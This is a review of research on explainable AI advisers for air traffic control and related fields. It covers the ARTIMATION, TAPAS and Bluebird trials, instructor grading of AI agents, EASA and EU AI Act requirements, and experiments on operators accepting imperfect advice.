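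The simplest display, which the team called the black box, draws only the proposed paths, with numbered orders along them and the smallest distance between the aircraft. In an example from *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025), one aircraft turns twice and passes 7.2 miles from another that holds its course. A controller can check what to order, in what sequence, and whether the result is safe. This is more than the name "black box" implies, since MAHALO gave controllers a separation figure only at its most transparent level. ARTIMATION therefore compared different amounts of transparency and did not test a display with none.

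The heat map also shows the paths that the algorithm tried and rejected. The software blurs each path slightly and adds them together, so colored areas form where many paths ran. Green marks changes of path that leave more than 7 miles between aircraft, and red marks those that leave less. A controller can check whether an aircraft could have turned the other way, and see how long they can delay a turn by looking at where the green ends.

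The heat map gives less information about combinations of turns. In the right-angle crossing from the worked example, a 15-degree right turn by aircraft A or a 15-degree left turn by B would count as green on its own. If both aircraft turn, the turns cancel out and the aircraft are back on a collision course. An overlap of green and red means that a path is safe only if the other aircraft also changes course enough, but the display does not show which pairs of paths are safe together.

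The storyboard is a series of pictures showing where each aircraft will be after each order. It sometimes adds a workable but less efficient alternative, and it ends with a "limit solution", which is what the controller would have to do after waiting. A controller can follow the plan step by step, compare it with another and judge how urgent it is. The storyboard comes closest to explaining why the adviser chose one solution over another.

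Hurter and colleagues do not describe any display of the scores, although the scores determined which solution the algorithm selected. A controller could see that an alternative was safe without learning whether it scored worse because of an extra order or a longer detour. In the debriefings, experts said they were unsure which parameters the algorithm used.

### Testing the displays

Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, report a test with 21 participants at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. The abstract gives 10 experts and 11 students, but the main text gives 11 experts and 10 students, as do Cartocci and colleagues. The experts were mostly instructors and averaged 15 years of operational experience. The students were about to leave for their first control centres.

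In each scenario, participants watched 45 seconds of simulated traffic, then studied one of the displays for 30 to 60 seconds. They drew the solution they would give and answered questions about the proposal. Each participant saw each display in three scenarios, the first for practice, and the researchers varied the order of the displays. Participants wore sensors that recorded brain activity and the skin's electrical activity.

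These conditions favoured the richer displays. Participants had no other traffic to manage and could not move on in less than 30 seconds, whereas controllers in the main MUFASA experiment answered in about five. The drawings could have shown whether a display led people to better or worse solutions, but Hurter and colleagues report no results from them.

The 2022 paper gives average ratings from the first nine experts, on a scale from 1 to 5.

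| Statement | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why it was generated (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why it was generated (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
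| It improved my awareness of the conflict | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |
| I would like to use it in future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |
| I like the interface | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |

The extra information made the solution seem harder to understand and left experts no more confident that they knew why the algorithm had proposed it. The second result is more damaging, because the heat map and storyboard were meant to explain why. For the full sample, the team merged the two questions about understanding because the answers were correlated, and found that participants understood the black box better than the storyboard (p = .030). The merged result doesn't distinguish between understanding a solution and knowing the reason for it.

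In 2022, Hurter and colleagues concluded that more explanation increased trust and awareness of the situation, but the evidence is weak. The largest gap in average confidence was 0.33, a total of three rating points across nine people, and the largest gap in awareness was a total of two points. Across all 21 participants, the team found no significant difference in trust between the displays.

### Experts and students

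All 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because they could decide faster with it. One remarked that controllers "have one second to understand the proposal by a tool". Experts also complained that the coloured areas of the heat map covered other information and made it hard to tell which aircraft were in conflict. They said red was a poor choice because on a controller's screen it means immediate action is needed.

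Students were more open to the alternatives, although six of the ten still chose the black box as the tool they would want to use. Three chose the heat map and one the storyboard. Those who liked the heat map said it let them work out their own solution and allow for things the algorithm ignored, such as turbulence. They used it much as controllers use the solution space diagram, to look for options rather than to check the machine's reasoning.

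The debriefings suggest that the two groups also judged the advice differently. Experts compared it with their own solution, which they assumed was better until shown otherwise. They pointed out that the algorithm tended to move few aircraft, while they would often move several to avoid penalising one flight heavily. Students gave both solutions equal weight, and more often said that a mismatch made them doubt their own. When advice does not conform to their own solution, experts may therefore reject it even if it is good, while students may abandon a good plan.

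Students gave higher ratings than experts for trust, usability, acceptability and the tool's effect on their work. Experience may explain the difference, but the experts were also 19 years older on average and had long used other tools, and many taught the subject for a living. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that two groups represent expertise crudely, and suggest including newly licensed controllers in future studies.

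### Workload and willingness to use

Cartocci and colleagues' analysis from late 2025 covers only the black box and the heat map. It uses two measures from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp:

workload index = theta power at the front of the head / alpha power towards the back

acceptance index = alpha power at the right front − alpha power at the left front

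Theta and alpha are slow brain rhythms. With mental effort, theta tends to rise at the front of the head and alpha to fall towards the back, so the workload index goes up. The acceptance index is based on a theory that links left frontal activity with wanting to approach something and right frontal activity with wanting to withdraw. Alpha is weaker where the brain is more active, so a higher index suggests approach.

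The table gives the p-value for each comparison.

| Outcome | Between displays | Between experts and students | Display effect differing by expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG workload | .034 | .454 | .939 |
| EEG acceptance | .070 | .094 | .421 |
| Willingness to use | .048 | .002 | .427 |
| Perceived effect on work | .620 | < .001 | .568 |

The workload index was lower with the heat map, by a similar amount for experts and students. Cartocci and colleagues infer that the heat map saved effort by making the recommendation clearer. But participants may instead have given up on a cluttered display, which would also lower the index. Measures of speed or accuracy could help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers acknowledge that they had none. Differences between people accounted for most of the variation in the index, and the display for only 1.6 per cent.

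The questionnaires included no workload rating, so the EEG result can't be compared with a self-reported figure. The controllers' comments, however, suggest the opposite of the EEG result. Most expected the richer displays to take more time to analyse and double-check, which could add to their workload during real operations or distract them from the rest of the sector. The EEG result and the comments could both be true, since the EEG recorded effort on a single conflict with time to spare, and controllers were imagining a busy shift.

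The result for willingness to use is harder to accept. Cartocci and colleagues say that participants were more willing to use the tool with the heat map, but in the 2024 paper the same 21 people, answering the same two questions, found the black box more acceptable (p = .033). The 2024 result is more credible because the nine experts in the earlier table rated the black box a full point higher on average across these two questions. For the heat map to come out ahead overall, students would have had to favour it so strongly that the effect of the display differed sharply between the groups. Cartocci and colleagues found no significant difference of that kind, so their paper has probably reversed the direction of the preference.

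In the 2024 paper, the EEG acceptance index was highest for students with the heat map and for experts with the storyboard, although the experts said they did not want to use it. None of these differences was statistically significant. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the index reflects an instinctive reaction, before habit and operational concerns influence judgment. Even so, an instinctive liking for a picture would be a weak reason to put it on a controller's screen.

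Expertise therefore clearly affected how favourably people rated the tool overall, but there is much less evidence that it affected which display suited them. The 2024 paper found that experts rated the black box significantly more acceptable than the heat map and students did not, but this does not by itself show that the groups' preferences differ.

### Crediting a prediction to its inputs

ARTIMATION also built a tool that predicts how late a flight will take off. CORDIS's *Catching up with ARTIMATION* dates the resulting paper to June 2023. The researchers compared three methods, LIME, SHAP and DALEX, that explain a prediction by dividing it among the model's inputs. This is called feature attribution. Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, give the general form:

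prediction ≈ average prediction + credit for input 1 + credit for input 2 + …

Suppose a model predicts a delay of 10 minutes for the average flight. For one flight it predicts 40 minutes, because the aircraft is arriving late from its previous trip and a traffic restriction applies. The model would predict 22 minutes given only the late arrival and 16 minutes given only the restriction.

SHAP credits each input with the average amount it adds across every order in which the inputs could enter. The late arrival adds 12 minutes if it enters first (22 − 10) and 24 if it enters second (40 − 16), so its credit is 18. The restriction adds 6 if it enters first and 18 if it enters second, so its credit is 12. The two credits and the average of 10 add up to 40. With many inputs, SHAP often has to approximate, because 42 inputs already have about 4.4 trillion combinations.

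LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the flight and records what the model predicts for each. It then fits a simple formula, such as a weighted sum, to the copies most like the original. The weights in the formula become the explanation. DALEX is a software toolkit with several methods, including one that adds the inputs in a single order. In the example, that method would attribute either 12 or 24 minutes to the late arrival, depending on the order.

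The 2023 study found that the methods could reproduce the model's individual predictions, but controllers preferred an explanation designed around the user and found it more usable. The choice of inputs may be part of the reason. Islam and colleagues, three of whom worked on ARTIMATION, used European flight records with 42 inputs, including calendar information, message types, weather and the aircraft's earlier flights. Feature attribution can only credit the model's inputs, and developers choose those inputs because they improve the prediction. A controller who learns that the day of the week added four minutes to a delay can do nothing about it, and would probably rather know when the flight will enter the sector and whether the sector will then be too full.

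### Explanations in planning and in live control

TAPAS tested whether the time available changes what operators need to know. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues describe one tool for planning traffic the day before and another for resolving conflicts as they arise. Spanish operational staff tried each tool for three days, at levels of automation ranging from supporting a human decision to acting automatically under human supervision.

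The planning tool looks for sectors where demand will exceed capacity by more than 10 per cent. It treats every flight as a separate decision-maker that can add as much as ten minutes of ground delay at each step of a simulated day. A neural network sets the delays. Because its workings are hard to follow, the team trained a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, to imitate it. Planners could open the tree for a particular flight and see the arguments for its delay and for an alternative.

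Planners considered the explanations appropriate, but said the tool gave too much detail, such as how the solution developed at each step. They expected this detail to be useful for training and certification, but not for daily work. The explanations covered single flights, and planners also wanted to see the effect on each sector, with totals for delay and flights affected. They were willing to let the tool act automatically without much explanation as long as it proved effective. They already rely on CASA, a EUROCONTROL algorithm that allocates delays, and trust it because it works, although it is a black box to them.

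The planners made limited use of the explanations even though they were preparing for the following day. If a tool's familiarity and good record also make people less inclined to examine how it works, lack of time cannot be the only reason explanations fail in control rooms, contrary to the common view.

For live conflicts, the TAPAS team left out explanations of the model. A table listed the aircraft involved, the time to the conflict, the predicted closest approach and a ranked list of possible orders. Controllers understood it quickly and said that more information would not have changed their understanding, because they had so little time and could already assess the situation from experience. They wanted to see one solution by default, with others on request. They also tended to accept orders that resolved the conflict even when they would have chosen differently, whereas ARTIMATION's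 experts were hesitant about solutions that were not their own.

The tool malfunctioned in some of the runs where it acted automatically, and the controllers always noticed and took over. Valle and colleagues say this was to be expected of well-trained staff. Controllers worried that years of monitoring would erode the skills needed to do this, and the three-day trial was too short to test whether it would.

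Valle and colleagues conclude that operators need different amounts of explanation at different times, and that seeing a solution's effects is more useful to them than an explanation of how the software found it. A summary from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs the research programme, lists as a main conclusion that trust matters more to operators than explanations. But TAPAS never offered controllers an explanation of the model during live conflicts, so it could not show that such an explanation would be useless. The two trials also differed in task, staff and software, as well as in the time available.

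Both projects recommend using explanations in training, so that operators know what the tool can do before they use it at work. Hurter and colleagues add that explanations could help staff understand unexpected behaviour after an event. These proposals are sensible, but they come from interviews and debriefings. Neither project tested whether operators trained with explanations used the tool better than those trained without them.

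### True to the model or merely plausible

An explanation is true to the model if the factors it names are the ones that produced the output, in the proportions it gives. It is plausible if a person finds it convincing. An explanation can be plausible without being true to the model, and user ratings measure only plausibility.

In the delay example, suppose a display credits the restriction with 25 minutes and the late arrival with 5. These figures also add up to 40, and a planner who deals with restrictions every day may find them convincing. But they are in the wrong order, because removing the late arrival lowers the prediction by 24 minutes and removing the restriction lowers it by only 18, so the late arrival has the larger effect on the prediction. SHAP gets the order right, but its credits are also easy to misread. It credits the restriction with 12 minutes, although removing the restriction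 would lower the prediction by 18, because the two causes reinforce each other.

Matching the model's output is therefore a weak test of an attribution. Islam and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether it is enough, and that the correct attributions are usually unknown. They propose generating artificial flight data with known patterns and comparing each attribution method with a baseline built from the model's own parameters. They check the baseline by deleting inputs and seeing how the predictions change. Such checks are uncommon. In a review they cite, 81 per cent of papers that called a machine-learning application explainable had not measured the quality of the explanations.

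Of the studies described here, only the delay study tested whether explanations were faithful to the model as well as what users thought of them. It found that the explanation methods could mimic the model, but this does not establish that they attributed its outputs to the right inputs. ARTIMATION's conflict trial measured users' opinions and physiological reactions. Its heat map is probably faithful to the algorithm's search, because the software draws it from candidates the algorithm tried, but it does not fully explain the choice because it leaves out the scores.

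TAPAS's decision tree is riskier because it is a separate model trained to reach the same decisions as the neural network. Suppose the network delays flights that will enter a crowded sector, and most of those flights leave between seven and nine in the morning. A tree that tests only departure time could match most of the network's decisions while giving the wrong reason for them. If the sector were crowded at noon instead, a planner relying on the tree would mispredict the network's decisions. Valle and colleagues asked planners whether the explanations were useful, but report neither how often the tree agreed with the network nor any test of whether the two used the same factors.

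## When controllers want an explanation and when regulators require one

The projects described so far chose what to show controllers and then tested their reactions. Fennedy and colleagues instead asked controllers whether they wanted an explanation, and for what purpose. Controllers mostly wanted one for work away from live traffic, and hardly ever when the advice matched their own view. European regulators, by contrast, are concerned with whether the person in charge can judge the system and overrule it.

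### Eleven reasons for wanting an explanation

The researchers interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries by video, for two to three and a half hours each. The controllers averaged 7.8 years of experience, and three were instructors. Only three held a rating for area control, the en-route work that most of the advisers in this research are designed for.

Each controller imagined a busy sector in which an AI system had detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. The interviewer then presented 11 possible reasons for wanting an explanation, in random order. The researchers had adapted the list from a general framework whose examples included estimating house prices and predicting diabetes. For each reason, controllers said whether they would accept the advice, whether they would need an explanation, and what it should contain.

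| Situation | Controllers who needed an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report on the decision | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Asking why two similar conflicts produced different advice | 6 of 8 |
| Learning from the system | 6 of 8 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 of 8 |
| Adjusting the advice slightly | 4 of 8 |
| Weighing the effect on another sector | 4 of 8 |
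| Doubting an unfamiliar system | 1 of 8, and 2 more on request |
| Agreeing with the advice | None, but 1 on request |

The other two reasons were checking that the advice was safe and suspecting that the system was biased, for instance towards higher aircraft. Controllers expressed a strong need for explanations in both cases, but the paper gives no counts.

All eight said they would accept advice that matched their own assessment. This is less informative than it sounds, because the question's premise was that they agreed with the advice.

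Controllers also ranked the reasons by importance. Safety came first, with a median rank of 1.5, while reports and supervisors came near the bottom, at 9.25 and 9.5. Controllers therefore agreed most on needing explanations for purposes they considered unimportant. One said these were "more suited for managers". The differences in rank were not statistically significant overall (p = .098), but a sample of eight could easily miss real differences.

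Part of the demand for explanations in reports was for help with paperwork. Controllers hoped the system would transcribe conversations, replay the traffic and cite the relevant regulations. Two thought it could write the report in a way that protected them. Such a report would defend the controller's decision rather than explain why the software proposed the turn. If the same software writes both the defense and the explanation, investigators who need an accurate account could receive one written to persuade them.

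Five of the eight participants saw no need for an explanation when they doubted the system. One of them said that people who distrust a system will be sceptical of its explanations too. These answers fit poorly with the view, shared by Fennedy and colleagues, that explanations build trust.

### Whether agreement can replace an explanation

These answers fit the earlier suggestion that conformance can partly replace transparency. One participant said they would already have an impression of the explanation, though that impression would be their own reasoning and not necessarily the software's.

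Agreement can also hide a mistake that the controller and the adviser share. Suppose the controller plans to turn A right by 15 degrees to pass behind B, and the adviser recommends the same turn, but neither has accounted for a third aircraft, C, on the new path. A list of the aircraft included in the adviser's calculation would show only B, and the controller might notice that C was missing. But a controller who agrees with the advice has little reason to open the list. The danger is greater with a personal model, which may reproduce the controller's oversights.

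Conformance also does not remove the demand for explanations when the advice is unfamiliar. Half of the controllers wanted one when they disagreed, and some said it could change their decision by revealing something they had missed. Others would reject the advice and move on. Fennedy and colleagues recommend contrastive explanations, which show why the system did not choose the alternative the controller had in mind. To provide one, the software would have to be given that alternative or predict it.

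The interviews are weak evidence about what would help controllers perform better. Nobody handled traffic or saw an explanation, so participants were predicting how they would behave under time pressure. Controllers in the MUFASA follow-up mispredicted their own solutions to a conflict that they had just been solving. The interviews also had only eight participants. Even if they had been a random sample of controllers, seven out of eight would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from 47 to almost 100 per cent. Fennedy and colleagues call the study preliminary and ask for objective measures in future work.

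Controllers asked for a "Why?" button that would highlight the relevant traffic or display a few keywords, and for a way to switch explanations off. For reviews after a shift, they wanted much more detail, along with a replay of the radar picture. All eight controllers also said that explanations had been very important in their training, although instructors explained the same situation differently and struggled to describe skills that had become automatic.

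### Watching two agents control traffic

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, developed the two agents that controllers watched in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*. Hawk, which the controllers had found too cautious when one aircraft was slowly catching up with another, follows rules. Falcon searches for the most efficient set of flight paths for many aircraft at once.

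The display circled the aircraft relevant to a selected flight and listed the agent's recent instructions. For Falcon, the display also drew the planned paths. Hawk has no plan beyond its next instruction, so controllers had to infer what it would do next from what it had already done.

"Relevant" also means different things for the two agents. Hawk marks any aircraft that might lose separation with the selected flight. Falcon starts with the aircraft that affect the selected flight, then adds any others that affect those aircraft, and plans for the whole group together. If A conflicts with B, and B with C, Falcon can circle C when the controller selects A, even if A and C never come close. The circle accurately reflects how Falcon plans, but a controller could reasonably call it a mistake. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which sets out the evidence needed to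 rely on Bluebird's simulator, therefore calls for developers to check what "relevant" means for each agent separately.

Controllers generally found Hawk easier to read. They valued seeing Falcon's complete plans, but one described the display as "a lot to interpret". Hawk also confused them when it kept giving headings to a flight that they thought should have returned to its own navigation. The display showed which traffic had influenced an instruction, but not why the agent had failed to give one.

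Seeing what the agents were doing did not make controllers trust them. Controllers often judged the agents' control to be below professional standards, and one described growing more negative each time an agent failed to act early on a pair of aircraft. The display was still useful because it gave controllers specific grounds for their distrust. However, the evaluation can't show how much the display contributed, because it had no comparison without the circles and plans. The paper also does not report how many controllers took part.

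### Grades from instructors

Other Bluebird research suggests that the distrust was justified. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted exercises from NATS's five-month basic course for trainee controllers. Instructors watched each agent handle three 30-minute exercises that its developers had not seen, and wrote a report on each. An assessor then gave a final grade for each of four skills.

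| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Falcon failed on safety although it never lost separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if they can't give any more, for instance because the radio fails. In the right-angle crossing from the worked example, an immediate 15-degree right turn for A meets this standard with respect to B. Leaving A on course and turning it in two minutes does not, even if the software predicts the same separation. Assessors found that Hawk failed to ensure separation in this sense six times and gave one unsafe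 instruction.

This is a problem for displays that show only the predicted closest approach. A figure of 7 miles could depend on an instruction that the pilot has not yet received. To know whether the margin was secure, a controller would need to see the plan, or at least what would happen without the next instruction.

The grades also suggest that conformance can mean matching the profession's standards rather than one person's habits. Hawk's developers based its rules on expert interviews and training material. Carvell and colleagues report that it scored higher than Falcon for controlling technique in the first round because its solutions were more recognisable. Unlike in MUFASA, familiarity here was more than a matter of taste, because some of the taught techniques are meant to keep traffic safe when something goes wrong.

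Human grading is also subject to error. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recordings of trainees or agents, and their rankings agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.59. They were at least as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees. The controllers in the observation study may also have watched different versions of the agents from those the instructors graded.

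### Keeping a detailed record and showing little of it

Bluebird's developers are also designing an agent that records its reasons as it works. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, which is meant for airspace where aircraft follow fixed lanes guided by GPS. The agent simulates the next hour of traffic and handles the earliest conflict first. It classifies the conflict by how the two aircraft are climbing or descending, the angle between their paths and their relative speeds.

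Each class of conflict has a ranked list of solutions, such as moving both aircraft to parallel lanes or sending one lower. Mallard tries the first solution and simulates the whole sector again, including variations in wind, slow pilots and lost radio contact. If the change causes a new conflict, it tries to resolve that one too. If it cannot find a safe combination within three changes, it goes back and tries the next solution on the list. It accepts the first plan that is safe for every aircraft.

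Mallard's record comes from the decision process itself, so it avoids the main weakness of the decision tree in TAPAS, which was a separate model imitating the one that made the decisions. If a controller asks why Mallard sent an aircraft lower instead of higher, the record might show that descending came earlier on the list and worked, so the program never tested a climb. That explanation would be accurate, though perhaps unsatisfying, and a controller who objected would know to take it up with the people who ranked the solutions.

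Kent and colleagues want to use the full record for training, testing and reviews. Users could step through each conflict, the solutions Mallard tried and the resulting changes. During live control, the screen would show only the proposed paths, the points where instructions are due, the instructions ready to send and any alerts. Controllers could still ask for the reasons. This plan closely matches what Fennedy's participants wanted, but Kent's team has not yet tested either display with controllers.

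There is a good case for keeping such records even if controllers seldom open them at work. Hawk's developers improved its planning and coordination after assessors described its mistakes, and a record of its reasons would have helped to find the faulty rules. Such records would also serve investigators better than a reconstruction written after the event.

Records are most useful if someone checks them. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* includes the claim that agents can explain their plans accurately enough, which experts can test by judging whether an agent identified the right aircraft. It also suggests that agents state what would have changed their decisions. In the worked example, an agent might state that it turned aircraft A because of aircraft B, and would have left A alone if B had been 1,000 feet higher. Researchers could check this by raising B in the simulator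 and running the agent again.

### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a lot of guidance on AI but has no binding requirement for explanations yet. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers machine-learning systems that assist people or work with them. EASA states that the paper is not definitive or detailed guidance, though developers can use it to prepare for approval. EASA (2026) proposed a third issue in June, which adds advanced automation and further AI techniques, and took comments until 12 August.

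EASA published its first proposed regulations in November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. The regulations EASA intends to amend include those on air traffic services and controller licensing.

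EASA's 2024 concept paper separates two kinds of explainability. Operational explainability is for the people who use the system and falls under human factors. Development explainability is for designers and auditors and falls under AI assurance, along with explanations produced after operations. An advisory system could therefore need a detailed record for investigators and a much simpler display for controllers.

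As Fennedy and colleagues quote it, EASA's definition of explainability calls for "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how the application produces its results. The information must also have the right level of detail and arrive at the right time. These conditions are more demanding than they look:

- *Reliable* information must be accurate, unlike the rationale that MAHALO's text gave for personal advice.
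- *Relevant* information has to help with the decision, which the day of the week in a delay prediction does not.
- *Timing* depends on the task. A paragraph that suits a planner working a day ahead is useless to a controller who answers in five seconds.

The definition also concerns how the software reached its result, so on a strict reading a solution space diagram would not be enough by itself. Yet experienced staff in ARTIMATION and TAPAS cared least about information on how the software reached its result.

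EASA's more recent summary allows for a simpler display. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) describes transparency as the information that people need to understand a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs. The level of explanation, it says, should suit the safety and operational context. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and tells authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal situations.

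The amount of evidence required will depend partly on the system's authority. An adviser that waits for the controller's approval fits EASA's first level, assistance. MUFASA's alternative rule, under which an unanswered advisory took effect after 15 seconds, looks more like the second level, where the system acts automatically under human oversight. According to EASA's comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a system's safety impact will also affect how much assurance it needs.

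### The AI Act in aviation and electricity control

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems that are directly relevant to advisers. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that describe its capabilities and limits. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand those limits, stay aware of the risk of over-relying on it, and disregard or override its output. Article 12 requires automatic logs. None of these articles requires the system to give a reason with every recommendation.

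These duties apply to aviation only indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that new aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements into account. EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as a response to those requirements. An AI system that advises air traffic controllers will therefore have to meet whatever version of the duties the aviation rules eventually contain, and those rules have no settled start date.

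The duties apply directly to some systems in electricity control. The Act lists as high-risk any AI used as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. The same entry covers road traffic but not air traffic. A tool that tells grid operators which line to disconnect to prevent a dangerous overload would probably qualify, since its failure could endanger people or property, but one that forecasts demand for a trading desk probably would not. The distinction matters because a grid operator may use both tools in the same control room.

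EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the EU Council gave final approval in June to an amendment to the Act. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the listed uses, including electricity, and the later one to AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, neither EASA's rules nor the Act's high-risk duties require an adviser in either field to provide explanations.

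The Act also gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but the right does not cover critical infrastructure. A household that loses power because an operator followed a system's advice could not use it to demand the reasons.

### Where the research guidelines differ from the rules

EASA treats users and investigators separately, which leaves room for ARTIMATION's proposal to use explanations in training and after unexpected events. The AI Act also leaves room for it, because the Act's transparency duty relies heavily on instructions supplied in advance. A provider could plausibly meet these requirements with good training, complete logs and a sparse live display.

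The joint guidelines from MAHALO and ARTIMATION conflict with the rules on one point, because they say controllers don't need transparency while the system is working correctly. The AI Act requires human oversight because the system might go wrong, and the overseer has to be able to notice when it does. A record of good performance can justify showing less, but a controller can't tell from it whether a particular advisory is wrong. The regulators have the better argument, particularly since MAHALO's results gave little support to low transparency.

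Neither the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems nor the main themes in EASA's 2026 summary address conformance, meaning whether advice matches the operator's own strategy. They neither encourage nor forbid a personal model. A developer could satisfy the transparency duties with advice that controllers find completely unfamiliar, as long as the controllers could interpret and reject it.

Some requirements would still affect a conformal adviser. Article 14's provision on over-reliance applies to any design that makes people more willing to accept advice, whether the advice is good or bad. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning to limit the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A personal model that retrains on advice the controller has accepted creates this kind of feedback loop.

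Assurance may be the largest obstacle to personal models. EASA expects representative data, testing for robustness and control over which version of a system is in use. MAHALO's 36 solutions per controller were too few even to train a personal model. A control centre that fitted separate models to 100 controllers might have to produce the evidence EASA expects for each model, and again whenever a controller's habits changed. It would also need a policy for habits that an instructor would mark as unsafe.

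## Transparency when the advice is sometimes wrong: uncrewed vehicles, ships and power plants

The MUFASA and MAHALO experiments included no deliberately wrong advice, so the controllers who accepted 19 of 20 advisories in one MUFASA follow-up risked nothing by doing so. Studies of uncrewed vehicles and ships have used advisers designed to make some mistakes. Participants often accepted more of the right advice when they could see how the adviser had reached it, but seldom rejected more of the wrong advice.

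### Why high acceptance can mean poor results

Suppose that an adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, and that an operator who rejects its advice finds a right answer 80 per cent of the time. (All the numbers in this illustration are invented.) The share of correct outcomes is

correct = ra + 0.8r(1 − a) + 0.8(1 − r)(1 − w)

where r is the share of advice that is right, a is the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and w is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts. The first term covers right advice that the operator accepts. The other two cover the right answers that the operator finds after rejecting right advice and after rejecting wrong advice.

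The table compares three operators, first with this adviser and then with one that is right only 60 per cent of the time.

| Operator | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Adviser right 90%: all advice accepted | Adviser right 90%: correct outcomes | Adviser right 60%: all advice accepted | Adviser right 60%: correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 75% | 55% | 73% | 89.1% | 67% | 71.4% |
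| Trusting | 90% | 70% | 88% | 90.6% | 82% | 68.4% |
| Discerning | 85% | 35% | 80% | 92.5% | 65% | 79.0% |

With the better adviser, the trusting operator accepts the most advice, but the discerning operator gets the best results. Operators who accept more of the worse adviser's advice get worse results.

The trusting operator accepts 15 percentage points more of both right and wrong advice than the sceptical one, and so is no better at telling one kind from the other. Accepting a right advisory raises the chance of a correct outcome from 80 to 100 per cent, while accepting a wrong one lowers it from 80 per cent to zero. Because the loss is four times the gain, accepting more of both improves outcomes only if the adviser is right more than 80 per cent of the time, which is how often the operator is right without it. A design that makes operators accept more of all advice will therefore do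 harm if the adviser is right less often than they are.

The formula also assumes that the operator finds a right answer as easily when the adviser is wrong as when it is right. This is unlikely if the adviser copies the operator, because it will tend to copy the operator's errors too. If an operator is right 80 per cent of the time, a perfect copy would be too, and each wrong advisory would match the mistake the operator was about to make. The operator would then be right 80 per cent of the time whether they accepted every advisory or rejected every one.

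An imperfect copy has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the discerning operator still rejects 65 per cent of wrong advice, but then finds a right answer only 30 per cent of the time because the adviser fails on problems the operator also finds hard. With the adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time, correct outcomes fall from 92.5 to about 89 per cent.

### Choosing an uncrewed vehicle

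Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and their colleagues at the University of Western Australia have used one task in a series of experiments. A participant, usually a student, sees a map with two uncrewed vehicles and decides which to send to a search area. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, and each mission gives these scores different weights. Hazards such as storms change a vehicle's scores only if they lie on its path. A program called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A. The participant chooses Plan A or Plan B and then learns which was right.

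The simpler display shows how heavily the program weights each score. The more transparent one adds bar graphs of the program's calculation. These show a symbol for each hazard the program counted and the amount it added or subtracted, with a green outline around the better vehicle's bar. Suppose travel time matters most, vehicle 1 needs 20 minutes, vehicle 2 needs 25, and a storm will delay vehicle 1 by 14. If the program leaves out the storm, it will recommend vehicle 1. The graph will show a 20-minute bar with no storm symbol above it, and a participant who compares the graph with the map can catch the mistake.

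In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students 100 missions with each display. The advice was right 75 per cent of the time.

| | Less transparent | More transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time to a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.52 | 4.24 |
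| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.41 | 2.60 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the difference in how often participants rejected wrong advice. Participants had only two vehicles to choose from, so rejecting wrong advice always gave them the right answer. These rates therefore imply that overall accuracy rose from 82.5 to 86.5 per cent. Out of 100 missions, participants rejected right advice about 7 times instead of 10.5, and accepted wrong advice about 7 times with either display.

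This pattern is easy to miss in the usual summary measure, called sensitivity or d′:

d′ = z(a) − z(w)

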